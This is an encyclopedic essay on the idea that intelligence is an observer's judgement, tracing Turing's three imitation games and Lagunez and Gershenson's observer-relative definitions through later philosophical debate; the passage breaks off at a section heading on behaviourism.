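# Intelligence as an observer's judgement: from Turing's test to any intelligent action

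## Turing's imitation games and what the judge decides in them

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a human judge exchanges typed messages with players in another room and has to say which is a person and which is a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing published it in 1950 and called it the imitation game. The result depends on what the judge believes after questioning the players, rather than on a count of right answers as in an ordinary intelligence test. It is the best-known example of the idea that intelligence is something an observer judges. Carlos Gershenson reported in 2001 that Mario Lagunez had extended this idea to any action by any system, with an observer judging whether the action was intelligent. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much such a judgement can establish and who should make it.

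Turing described his game three times, in 1948, 1950 and 1952, and changed the rules each time. The person who decides is a chess opponent in 1948, an "interrogator" in 1950 and a member of a "jury" in 1952. Other authors write of an observer or a distinguisher, and "judge" here means any of these.

### The chess game of 1948

The earliest version comes at the end of Turing's *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, unpublished in his lifetime. Hardly anyone had an electronic computer in 1948, so the machine in the game is a "paper machine", meaning a person with pencil and paper who follows written rules step by step. A and C are rather poor chess players. B works the paper machine, and should be a mathematician and chess player so that he can work it fairly fast. C sits in one room, receives moves from another, and plays against either A or the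 machine without knowing which. Turing set no score or number of games. He wrote that C may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing, and that the game was a rather idealised form of an experiment he had actually done.

C is thus a judge who takes part. In *Turing's First Imitation Game*, Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) observe that he assesses each contestant as an opponent, by its moves. They also suggest why Turing wanted a weak human player. Psychologists have found that weaker players choose moves mostly by searching through possibilities, while stronger ones rely more on recognising familiar positions. A weak player therefore works more as the paper machine does, and the game shows a human approximating a machine. This fits Turing's remark, elsewhere in the report, that a man approximates a machine when he concentrates and shuts out distractions. But it doesn't explain why C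 must also be a poor player, since nobody is comparing C with the machine. A simpler explanation covers both men. The paper machine played a "not very bad" game, so a strong A would have stood out by playing better, and a strong C might have worked out how the machine chose its moves.

Turing discussed that last danger just before describing the game, in a passage headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the properties of the thing. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if we see little plan behind it, he argued, we are hardly tempted to imagine intelligence. One man may therefore consider an object intelligent while another does not, because the second has found out the rules of its behaviour. Such a verdict is judge-relative, meaning that it can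 change with the judge even when the action stays the same. By "emotional" Turing seems to have meant that people apply the concept according to their own state of mind rather than by a fixed mathematical test, since earlier in the report he had contrasted the word with "mathematical".

In the chess game, B and C are in the positions of the two men. B has the rules in front of him and can see how they produce each move, while C sees only the moves.

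### The text game of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) dropped chess and let the judge ask about almost anything. He opened with the question of whether machines can think. He declined to answer it by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think", since that would make it a matter for an opinion poll, which he called absurd, and he replaced the question with a game.

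Turing first describes the game with three human players and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a judge (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. The judge asks questions and receives typewritten answers. A tries to mislead the judge. If asked about the length of his hair, for example, he can describe a woman's haircut. B tries to help the judge, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because A can write the same. At the end, the judge must say either that X is A and Y is B, or the reverse.

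A machine then takes the part of A. Turing asked whether the judge would now "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman, and he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with this one. Some commentators conclude that the machine has to pass for a woman. Jack Copeland argues against this reading in his introductions to *The Essential Turing* (2004). He says that Turing gave part B to a man later in the same paper, and that in 1952 he spoke of a machine pretending to be a man.

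The players answer in typed text, so the judge cannot count a machine's appearance or voice against it. The questions can still cover a wide range of subjects. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the player declines, and a chess problem, which it solves in fifteen seconds. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the player waits about thirty seconds and gives 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine in the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

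Turing also forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The judge would then be wrong at least three times in ten, compared with five in ten for blind guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the five minutes and the 70 per cent as part of a prediction about the year 2000, not as conditions of the test, though many people have since read them as the pass mark. Turing set no duration or number of rounds for the game. The word "average" also belongs to the forecast, whereas the 1950 rules did not restrict the judge's knowledge or skill.

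Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, lists three scoring methods that researchers have drawn from Turing's work. The machine may have to fool judges as often as Turing forecast, which was in 30 per cent of games, or more often than chance would. The third method compares how often judges mistake the machine for the human with how often they mistake the man for the woman in the man-and-woman game. These methods can give different results for the same machine. Suppose judges mistake the man for the woman in 20 per cent of games and the machine for the human in 25 per cent. The machine passes by comparison with the man, but falls short of the forecast and well short of chance. Turing's own words support the comparison with the man. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) insist on it in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, where they dispute that the language models that have passed recent versions of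 the game did so on Turing's terms.

### The jury of 1952

Turing changed the game again for a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC recorded the discussion in London on 10 January 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The Turing Digital Archive's catalogue entry for the script, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), gives the broadcast dates as 14 and 23 January.

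A jury now replaces the single judge, and its members "should not be expert about machines". They deal with one hidden player at a time, by typed message, and may make accusations as well as ask questions. The machine may hesitate or misspell to seem more human, and it passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury. Each jury judges quite a number of times, and Turing had the player sometimes be a man so that jurors would not answer "machine" every time without thinking. Newman said that, if he had understood the test properly, jurors may not go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method.

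| Version | Judge | What the judge sees | Question for the judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948, chess | A rather poor chess player, who is also the opponent | Chess moves | Is my opponent the man or the paper machine? | No set score; the judge finds it hard to tell |
| 1950, man and woman | An interrogator of either sex | Typed answers from both players | Which is the man and which the woman? | The man misleads the judge; the error rate becomes the yardstick |
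| 1950, machine and human | An interrogator, "average" in the forecast | Typed answers from both players | Which is the machine and which the human? | Judges err as often as in the man-and-woman game |
| 1952, broadcast | A jury without experts on machines | Typed answers from one player at a time | Is this a man or a machine? | The machine takes in a considerable proportion of the jury |

Copeland thinks the change to interviewing one player at a time made the test worse. A judge who faces a pair knows that one of them is human and has to choose, whereas a judge who faces a single player can avoid embarrassment by suspecting everyone of being a computer. In the January 2000 round of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs that used single interviews, judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. Turing's precaution of including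 some real people among the players evidently does not remove this bias.

Newman said that he would like to be present at such a match, but supposed it was a long way off if the jury could ask anything. Turing replied that it would take at least a hundred years. He had predicted fifty years in 1950, but the longer estimate did not necessarily mean he had changed his mind. Copeland points out that the earlier prediction was for a modest result, in which the judge is wrong three times in ten after five minutes, while the later one seems to concern a more substantial success.

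The exclusion of experts resembles the use of weak chess players in 1948. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) explains the exclusion by Turing's passage on emotional concepts. Experts can explain what a machine does, so they are less tempted to see intelligence in it, and Turing expected them to explain it away. Gonçalves adds that a verdict by ordinary people would show that the public's view of machines had changed, which specialists might be too close to notice. Turing gave neither reason in the broadcast, but the first is better supported because it rests on his own words.

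### "Which is the human?"

In Turing's 1950 game, the judge says which player is which. The organiser knows the right answer before the game starts, so anyone can count the judge's mistakes. None of these games requires the judge to say whether anything was intelligent, and there is no known right answer to check that judgement against.

Whether a judge identifies the machine doesn't always depend on how intelligent he finds it. He may think its conversation brilliant and still pick it out because it multiplied too fast. Turing acknowledged this problem when he considered the objection that his game is weighted against the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called the objection very strong, and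 answered only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. A judge who finds both players dull may also guess wrongly, and his error counts towards the machine's score even though it never impressed him.

Someone other than the judge therefore has to infer "it thinks" from "the judge took it for the human". This inference needs a premise, roughly that a thing thinks if ordinary people who question it freely cannot tell it from a thinking person. The 1948 report has the same gap. Turing wrote there about people calling an object intelligent, and then described a game in which C decides only whom he is playing.

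Turing came closest to the direct question when he compared his game to a viva voce, a university oral examination. The examiner questions one candidate, without having to guess its identity, and judges whether it really understands the subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined a machine defending its own sonnet in this way, explaining that "a spring day" would not scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

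### Evidence of intelligence, or part of what it is

A judge's verdict is *evidential* if it indicates intelligence that exists independently of the verdict. A doctor's diagnosis is evidential in this sense, because whether a patient has measles doesn't depend on what the doctor says, and better doctors are wrong less often. A verdict is *constitutive* if it is part of what makes the thing intelligent, much as people's readiness to accept a banknote is part of what makes it money. A judge who takes a machine for a human is wrong about its identity on either view. On the evidential view he may also be wrong about its intelligence, but on the constitutive view he can't be, provided he is the right sort of judge in the right conditions.

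The viva voce supports the evidential view, since an examiner uses it to discover something that was already true of the candidate. So does Turing's concession that machines which think in an unhuman way would fail the game, because it means that at least some thinking does not depend on this judge's verdict. Copeland infers that Turing cannot have been defining thought, since a machine that fails the game may still think, even though success may be enough to show thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and treats success as a matter of probability. Success in each long game against skilled players should raise our confidence that the machine is intelligent, and later failures should lower it. The philosopher James Moor, who also reads the game as a way of gathering evidence, points out that we would withdraw the verdict if we learned that a hidden person was running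 the machine by remote control.

In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot uses the 1948 passage to reply to Moor. She argues that if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no observer-independent fact about it for the evidence to support. On her reading, the judge's responses help determine whether the machine thinks, which makes intelligence a response-dependent concept, as colour is often held to be. She can also point to Turing's scoring, which compares how often judges go wrong about the machine with how often they go wrong about a man.

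Proudfoot's argument relies heavily on one sentence, which is about the extent to which we *regard* something as behaving intelligently. People's opinions about a painting's age also depend on their training, but the painting has an age regardless. Gonçalves reads the passage more weakly, as a remark about how readily people attribute intelligence and how readily experts refuse to. Turing's phrase about a temptation to imagine intelligence fits this reading well, because temptation and imagination commonly lead to error. Proudfoot can answer that Turing then designed a test in which the machine does well precisely when the judge gives in to that temptation.

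The ban on experts is also compatible with both readings. If judges merely gather evidence, it seems odd to exclude the best informed, although one might do so because an expert would catch the machine by some quirk unrelated to thinking. If the judge's response is part of what intelligence is, the ban specifies whose response counts. Turing's remarks about language are ambiguous too. He called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which is odd if he believed there was a definite fact to discover. Yet he also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting contradiction. People might come to speak this way because they had discovered that machines think, or the new usage might take the place of such a discovery.

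Turing returned to the theme in the 1952 broadcast. He said that as soon as we see cause and effect at work in the brain, we stop calling it thinking and regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work". One might then be tempted, he suggested, to define thinking as the mental processes we do not understand. Jefferson supposed that he meant our ignorance of the brain's wiring. Turing denied this, saying that we know the wiring of our machines and they still do things we had not expected, because working everything out beforehand is too much trouble. Newman compared the listener who loses interest at this point to a visitor in Ravenna who looks at the church mosaics through binoculars and announces that they are only little coloured stones.

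One of Turing's own examples shows that a thing is not intelligent merely because we don't understand it. In 1950 he described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from those they had already seen. Nobody would have taken this program for a mind. The 1948 passage can account for this, since an observer who sees little underlying plan is no more tempted to imagine intelligence than one who understands the plan. In 1952 Turing also required that the machine do "interesting things", and he introduced the whole definition with the words "If this is right". He suggested calling machines that pass his test "Grade A", to leave open whether they think.

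## Any action, any observer: the definition of Lagunez and Gershenson

Turing's judge has to say which of two players is the human. Mario Lagunez proposed a simpler arrangement, in which the judge says directly whether something acted intelligently, and it doesn't have to pass for anything else. His definition survives in *Artificial Societies of Intelligent Agents*, a thesis for a computing engineering degree in Mexico by Gershenson García (2001), who quoted it without citing a publication. Gershenson, who has since published as Carlos Gershenson, described simulated animals that learn from experience and imitate one another. Early artificial intelligence had mostly copied abstract abilities such as proving theorems and playing chess. Gershenson belonged to a newer school that started from what animals do easily, such as finding food and escaping predators, and he needed a sense of "intelligent"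 that covered these abilities.

Under Lagunez's definition, a person, a robot or any other system must perform an action before we can call it intelligent, and "a third person (an observer)" then judges whether it performed the action intelligently. Gershenson, in *Behaviour-Based Systems*, the thesis's first chapter, agreed and added that the judgement depends entirely on the observer's criteria, so one observer may call an action intelligent while another disagrees. By his own criterion, a creature that can survive in its environment is intelligent to some degree. He expected other people to have other criteria, and thought that earlier definitions of intelligence were merely the criteria of whoever wrote them.

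The observer judges an action, but we want to apply the word "intelligent" to a person or a machine. Lagunez did not say how to get from one to the other. A weak chess player sometimes finds a brilliant move, and few people would call him a brilliant player for that. A judge could watch many actions before deciding, but the definition does not require it.

Gershenson called the definition similar to Turing's, although it leaves out most of Turing's setup. It requires no conversation, so the judge can assess a bee's flight or a robot's route across a room. The agent isn't hidden, and the judge may know that it is a machine. It doesn't compete with a human or have to deceive anyone. The definition keeps a judge who is separate from the agent and who decides afterwards, based on what the agent did. For Gershenson, the action (the "what") matters more than the functioning (the "how"), and he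 was willing to call an answer intelligent even if the machine that gave it was not conscious of what it was doing.

These omissions remove a difficulty that Turing had admitted, that a machine might lose his game because it thinks in an unhuman way. Lagunez's judge can call such a machine intelligent. But nobody can count the judge's mistakes, as the organiser of the imitation game can, because there is no known right answer. Lagunez also does not ban experts from judging, as Turing did, so the engineer who wrote a robot's program may judge it. If Turing was right about people who understand the workings, that engineer will be the hardest judge to impress.

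Gershenson later described Lagunez's proposal as a generalisation of Turing's test. This is roughly right if the conversation is the action and the judge's criterion is whether a human could have produced it. Lagunez let the judge choose the criterion, which Turing had fixed. The match isn't exact, because Turing's machine succeeds by misleading judges as often as a man does over many games, which can't be established from a single verdict.

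### Observed, not possessed

Lagunez described what must happen before we *say* that something is intelligent. Someone could accept this and still believe that the thing was intelligent all along, and that the judgement is only evidence of its intelligence. Gershenson went further and wrote, "Intelligent actions are the ones people judge to be intelligent." Taken literally, this means that the judgement is what makes an action intelligent. He compared this view to a saying of the ancient Greek philosopher Metrodorus of Chios, that all things are what one thinks of them.

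Yet he headed a section in the thesis's introduction with the motto "Objects do not depend on the concepts we have of them". The two statements are compatible if the slogan is about how we apply a word. A bee makes the same flight whatever we call it, and calling the flight intelligent only classifies it. Gershenson encouraged this reading when he described "intelligent" as an adjective for clarifying a behaviour after it has happened. But this reading makes the slogan much less surprising, since people decide how to apply every adjective.

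A year later, in *Contextuality*, Gershenson tried to explain what a judge's criteria depend on. He defined a context as the set of circumstances and conditions that surround and determine an idea or concept. These may be physical, social or personal. Whether parallel lines meet, for example, depends on the geometry we are using. He held that mistakes depend on context too. When a programmer types a wrong line of code, their brain and fingers obey the laws of nature, and the line is an error only because the result isn't what the programmer wanted. A frog that snaps at a small dark moving object that isn't a fly has made no mistake by its own standards, because it has no concept of a fly. Likewise, a stupid action would be one that fails to meet somebody's expectations, and the system that performed it need not be faulty.

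In *On the Notion of Cognition* (2003), Gershenson applied this idea to cognition, which he understood as acquiring knowledge. He argued that if a system acts successfully, we can say it knows what to do in that situation, and that success depends on a context and an observer. A bee is cognitive in the context of navigation but not of chess. He concluded that cognition is "rather observed than possessed" by a system, and that a cognitive system needs an observer just as a brain needs a body and an environment. This applies to people too, since we also describe our own cognition.

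Gershenson based part of his argument on computer simulations. Researchers had built artificial animals from explicit rules, from networks of simple units and from collections of basic behaviours, and found that different designs could do many of the same things about equally well. An observer could also describe one design in the terms of another, for instance by saying a network followed rules. Gershenson inferred that reasoning and behaviour are descriptions we give of systems, not properties the systems have.

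The simulations support a weaker conclusion, that cognition might not depend on how a system is built. It could still be independent of any observer. A clock can use a pendulum or a quartz crystal, but it runs fast or slow whether or not anyone is looking. Gershenson's stronger claim rests on his account of success. An action succeeds only in relation to some goal, and he thought that the observer supplies the goal. This is plausible for a chess program but less so for a bee, which will starve if it can't find food, whatever goal anyone ascribes to it.

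Gershenson also brought back a comparison with humans, which he likened to Turing's test restricted to one context. He saw no intrinsic cognitive difference, for a given task, between a person and a simple robot that solve it equally well in the same context. In his view, we call the person cognitive but hesitate to call the robot cognitive because we use different terminology for each.

### Satisfaction as a score

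Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as Information Processing*, repeated Lagunez's definition and concluded from it that "there is no intrinsically intelligent behavior". The same action can be intelligent or not, depending on the context, the judge and the judge's expectations. He then gave his own definition, that we can describe an agent as intelligent if it transforms information, its own or its environment's, to increase its satisfaction. Satisfaction, written σ, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the agent has fulfilled its goals, such as survival, happiness, power or understanding.

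Gershenson had been using σ in engineering since the middle of the 2000s. Gershenson, in *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems*, calculated the satisfaction of a whole system from that of its parts. If there are n parts of the same kind and they count equally, the system's satisfaction is their average:

σ(system) = (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ) / n

Parts that matter more receive larger weights. In a footnote he called σ "a property of the agents", unlike the score in most genetic algorithms (programs that evolve solutions by selection), which a programmer imposes from outside. By 2021 he was saying that σ depends on an observer, who decides the agent's goals, boundaries and scale. The two statements conflict unless the footnote means only that σ varies with the agent's state once somebody has fixed the goals.

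In the 2001 version, a judge watches an action and gives a verdict, perhaps by criteria he has never put into words. In the 2021 version, he has to say what the agent is trying to achieve, what counts as part of the agent and how closely to look. Anyone can then calculate the score, and judges who make the same choices and measurements must get the same result. If they disagree, they can find out which choice they made differently. But a judge can no longer give credit for an elegant solution or a good attempt unless he has made elegance or effort one of the goals.

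The choice of scale can reverse an observer's judgement of an action. Gershenson (2008), in *The Sigma Profile*, used the example of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can either cooperate, giving up something so that the other gains more, or defect, giving up nothing. Suppose that a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other gains 2. A player who defects while the other cooperates gains 2, but would gain only 1 if both cooperated. The pair together gains 2 if both cooperate and 1 if only one does. An observer who treats the player as the agent will think the defection clever, but one who treats the pair as the agent will not. Gershenson used these payoffs directly as satisfactions, although one would have to rescale them to fit between 0 and 1.

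Gershenson obtained a similar division in a simulation in which creatures wander about, eat, reproduce and sometimes join groups, where they use less energy. He measured a creature's satisfaction by its energy, from 0 at death to 1 when it is about to reproduce, and the system's satisfaction by the proportion of creatures in the largest group. He ran the simulation a hundred times, for ten thousand steps each, with different values for the advantage of being in a group. As the advantage grew, the system's satisfaction rose and the creatures' satisfaction fell, even though the population increased. The rise in the system's satisfaction depends on his decision to treat one large group as the system's goal. An observer who preferred plenty of uneaten food would have reported a decline, because the amount of food left also fell.

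### A robot that leaves the room half done

A constructed example shows how many choices the judge has to make. A robot starts cleaning a room with a full battery. At eleven o'clock it has cleaned half the floor and has 20 per cent of its charge left, so it breaks off and drives to its charger. By noon it is fully charged, and by one o'clock it has cleaned the other half. If it had carried on at eleven, it would have cleaned another eighth of the floor and then stopped with a flat battery. (The drive to the charger is short enough to ignore.)

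One judge wants a clean floor and takes σ to be the proportion of the floor that is clean. Another wants a working robot and takes σ to be the battery's charge, much as Gershenson did with his simulated creatures.

| Time | Clean floor, if the robot leaves | Clean floor, if it carries on | Charge, if it leaves | Charge, if it carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 12:00 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.0 | 0 |
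| 13:00 | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.2 | 0 |

Two judges watch the robot travel to its charger. By noon, the judge who wants a working robot has seen σ rise from 0.2 to 1.0. The judge who wants a clean floor has seen no change, and can object that the robot would have done better to keep cleaning. The judges disagree only about the goal. On either view, the trip counts as information processing because the robot turned a low battery reading into a change of course.

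Observers may also change their verdicts as time passes. By one o'clock the floor is clean, and the observer who wanted it clean can call the interruption intelligent, unless he needed it clean for guests at noon. In his paper on self-organising systems, Gershenson warned that satisfaction may fall in the short term and rise in the long term, and suggested adding it up over an interval. Here the result depends on which interval is chosen. If the robot works at a steady speed, the floor's average score between eleven and one is 0.625 if the robot leaves and about 0.617 if it carries on. Over a slightly shorter interval, the average would be higher if it carried on.

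The word "increase" is unclear too. At one o'clock the battery is back at 0.2, where it was at eleven, so σ has not increased for the judge who wants a working robot. But 0.2 is better than the flat battery the robot would have had if it had carried on. The judge has to decide whether to compare the result with the starting point or with what would have happened otherwise.

A judge who wants both things can combine the two scores in a weighted average. Leaving at noon scores higher than carrying on as long as the clean floor has less than eight ninths of the weight. Most people would probably give it less than that, which may be why the robot's behaviour seems sensible. The calculation doesn't determine which weight to use.

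Suppose somebody has unplugged the charger. The robot makes the same journey in response to the same reading, but its battery runs flat. Gershenson's phrase "to increase its satisfaction" could refer to the result, in which case the robot did not act intelligently, or to the purpose of the processing, in which case it acted as intelligently as before. A judge using Lagunez's original definition could say that the robot did the right thing and had bad luck.

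### Pask, Brooks and the choice of a frame

The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask had given the observer a similar role in the 1970s. In his contribution to Nicholas Negroponte's book *Soft Architecture Machines*, he described intelligence as a property that an external observer ascribes to a conversation if and only if the dialogue shows understanding. In Pask's theory, understanding a topic requires a participant to be able to explain it and show how to arrive at it, not just give a right answer.

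Pask's observer may ascribe intelligence only where there is understanding, whereas Lagunez's may use any criterion. Pask's observer also ascribes intelligence to the conversation rather than to either participant. If a pupil and a teaching machine work out a proof together, he can call the exchange intelligent without deciding how much of the credit belongs to the machine. Lagunez's observer has to pick out one agent's action first. Pask's account doesn't cover the bee or the cleaning robot, unless we stretch "conversation" to include their interactions with their surroundings.

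The roboticist Rodney Brooks is closer to Gershenson, who cites him as a founder of the behaviour-based school. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) wrote that "Intelligence is in the eye of the observer". His robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had no central planner. They ran several simple behaviours at once, such as avoiding obstacles, and an observer could see perception or planning in the outcome although no component perceived or planned. Brooks argued that we cannot locate such a system's intelligence in any one part and can judge it only by the system's total behaviour and how that behaviour appears in relation to the environment.

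This is a reason to look at the whole robot, but it doesn't show that the observer's opinion makes the robot intelligent. Brooks also wrote that a robot's intelligence comes partly from its sensors, its body and its situation in the world, and that the dynamics of its interaction with the world determine it. Those dynamics are the same whoever is watching. His robots had to keep working when visitors walked through the laboratory or someone moved the furniture, and anyone could check whether they did. Brooks repeated the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon's observation that an ant's complicated path across a beach reflects the complexity of the beach more than that of the ant. Brooks's observer can therefore be wrong about where the complexity comes from, for example by crediting it to the ant, and this fits an evidential view better than it fits Gershenson's slogan.

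Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and the University of Alberta, have since reached a position much like Gershenson's without relying on him. Their paper, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, is about agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and leaves open how agency relates to intelligence. They argue that an observer must make four choices, which together form a reference frame, before judging whether a system is an agent. The observer must draw a boundary around the system, choose the variables that show whether it causes its own actions, decide what counts as a meaningful goal, and decide which changes in its behaviour count as adapting.

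Gershenson's list of goals, boundaries and scale overlaps with this one. The boundary of a person tapping the ground with a stick may or may not include the stick, depending on what the person is doing. To illustrate goals, Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. If we say that its goal is to set the room to 20 degrees, it works perfectly. They support the point with a result from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero, so behaviour alone can't reveal the goal. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not proved it formally.

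*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the objection, in a footnote, that this view makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But a property can depend on a frame of reference and still be a matter of fact. It is a fact that a train is doing 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Similarly, once a judge has said that the goal is a clean floor by one o'clock, it is a fact that the robot achieved it. However, physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and no one has offered a rule for converting a verdict about agency or intelligence. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how to make it well.

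### A rock that knows how to fall

If an observer may choose any goal, they can choose one that the system is bound to reach. Abel and colleagues mention a rock whose goal is to roll down a hill, or to convince all observers that it is a rock. Everything would then seem to be intelligent, and the word "intelligent" would no longer distinguish anything.

Gershenson accepted most of this for cognition. In 2003 he wrote that a tree knows when spring comes because it blossoms, and that a rock knows how to fall, if we can find a context where this makes sense. He added that an oxygen atom knows how to bind to two hydrogen atoms, which humans do not. He concluded that cognition is everywhere, and that we can distinguish what has it from what lacks it only within a specific context.

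Lagunez's definition is less exposed to the objection than the 2021 definition. He required an observer to judge the action intelligent, and hardly anybody judges a falling rock intelligent. His definition gives us no argument against someone who does, but it doesn't make the rock intelligent by itself. The 2021 definition is more vulnerable because Gershenson replaced the observer's judgement with a score, σ. Once an observer has ascribed to a rock the goal of reaching the ground, σ rises as the rock falls, even if nobody would judge it intelligent. In *The Sigma Profile* Gershenson had already ascribed to an electron the goal of reaching a state of minimum energy, and had said that any phenomenon can be described as an agent. The requirement that the agent transform information could exclude rocks and electrons, but only if transforming information means more than changing state, and Gershenson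 had written in *Contextuality* that everything can represent information.

He replied that systems differ in complexity. Atoms and humans differ in cognitive ability, he said, but only by degree. He suggested measuring the difference by how much a system transforms its inputs to produce its outputs. A rock stays on the ground or falls if it is in the air, so a short description covers nearly everything it does. A cat is harder to predict and therefore has higher cognition.

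This ranks the rock and the cat correctly, but Gershenson conceded that any measure of complexity is relative to a level of description. He cited work by John Kolen and Jordan Pollack to show that complexity depends on who observes a phenomenon and how they measure it. The reply therefore depends on the observer, just as the claim it defends does. Complexity isn't a reliable sign of intelligence either. Gershenson's paper on self-organising systems lists the weather, along with brains and cities, as a typical complex system. A thunderstorm has a vast number of interacting parts and is hard to predict, yet few people would call it intelligent.

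Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, offers a measure that does without ascribed goals. It divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs that a system can produce by the length of the system's description:

intelligence density = log N / C

Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict another. A logic gate with two outputs and a 4-bit description scores (log₂ 2) / 4, or 0.25. A rock has at most one distinguishable response, so it scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A river also scores about 0, since it runs downhill in much the same way whether the slope is 30 or 31 degrees.

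Choi cares more about what happens as the range of inputs grows. A table of products has to get longer to cover larger numbers, whereas a fixed procedure for multiplying can handle them all, and Choi says that only the procedure knows multiplication. This gives a clearer reason to rank systems than Gershenson's remark about complexity, and an observer can't raise a rock's score by ascribing a convenient goal to it. But the observer still has to choose the domain and the level of description. For Choi, a brain examined through its synapses and sentences is a different system from the same brain examined through its molecules and folded proteins. Choi doesn't see this as a defect, because intelligence is always intelligence in some domain.

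The objection is less damaging once the context is fixed. If the context is finding the way back to the hive, a judge can tell the bees that succeed from those that get lost. A bee whose usual route is blocked may find another, while a rock that lands on a ledge stays there. A judge can therefore use Gershenson's criterion to separate better actions from worse ones in navigation or cleaning. But the criterion gives no way to decide which contexts are worth using, and it doesn't rule out judging from the rock's point of view.

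Gershenson had called this the "silly proposition problem" in 2002. For any silly proposition, he wrote in *Contextuality*, there is at least one context in which it is true, and whether a context is silly depends on yet another context. He hoped that experience would help to identify silly contexts and that useful ones would outlast them. On that basis he could have dismissed the knowing rock as a useless description, because physics already explains why rocks fall. But a year later he asked how useful it is to describe a particle in terms of cognition, and answered, "It is not about usefulness."

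## The view that a normal judge in fixed conditions sets the standard

Gershenson let any observer apply any criterion, so he could not rule out an observer who judges a falling rock intelligent. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, also thinks an observer's response helps make something intelligent, but she counts only the response of a normal observer in fixed conditions. She attributes this view to Turing and explains it by comparing intelligence with colour.

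### From red to intelligent

A concept is response-dependent if it applies to things because of how people respond to them in certain conditions. Colour is the usual example, and Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, starts from a simple theory of it:

x is red if and only if x looks red to normal subjects in normal conditions.

A ripe tomato looks brownish under a yellow street lamp, and a colour-blind person may not be able to tell it from an unripe one. It is still red, because street lamps are not normal lighting and colour-blind people are not normal judges of colour. People can therefore be wrong about colours and correct one another, even if being red is just looking red to normal judges in normal light. Some philosophers give similar accounts of beauty and moral goodness.

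The theory would be empty if "normal" meant "whatever it takes to get the colour right". Anyone who proposes a theory of this kind has to say who the normal subjects are, and what the normal conditions are, without relying on the answer. For intelligence, Proudfoot finds both in Turing's descriptions of his games. Her criterion, in which x is a computer, is roughly this:

x is intelligent if, in the actual world and in an unrestricted imitation game, x appears intelligent to an average interrogator.

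"Unrestricted" means the judge may ask about almost anything. This excludes the 1948 version of the game, in which a program that could only play chess might have done well. "Average" means the judge is not an expert on machines.

The phrase "in the actual world" excludes a famous imaginary machine described by the philosopher Ned Block. It stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up what to type next. It would fool the judge, yet few people would call it intelligent. Block concedes that the machine would need too many stored strings to exist, so it will never play the game, and Proudfoot's criterion doesn't apply to machines that are only conceivable. Turing and Newman discussed a similar case in 1952. Newman said he could easily write a program that found the best chess move by analysing every possible game, but that it would take thousands of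 millions of years.

Proudfoot wrote "if" and not "only if" because Turing admitted that a machine might think in an unhuman way and fail the test. Passing is enough for intelligence, but the criterion can't be used to show that something is not intelligent. It also doesn't apply to bees or cleaning robots, which can't hold a conversation. Lagunez's definition covers far more cases, but it can't be used to decide any of them.

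The word "appears" also needs care. In a footnote to an earlier statement of the criterion, Proudfoot said that the machine must fool the judge at least as often as the man does in the game between the man and the woman. Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, takes this rule to be all that "appears intelligent" means here (*Deceptive Appearances*, 2020). If so, the criterion has the same weakness as Turing's game, in which a wrong guess counts in the machine's favour even if the machine never impressed the judge.

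### Was Turing a behaviourist?

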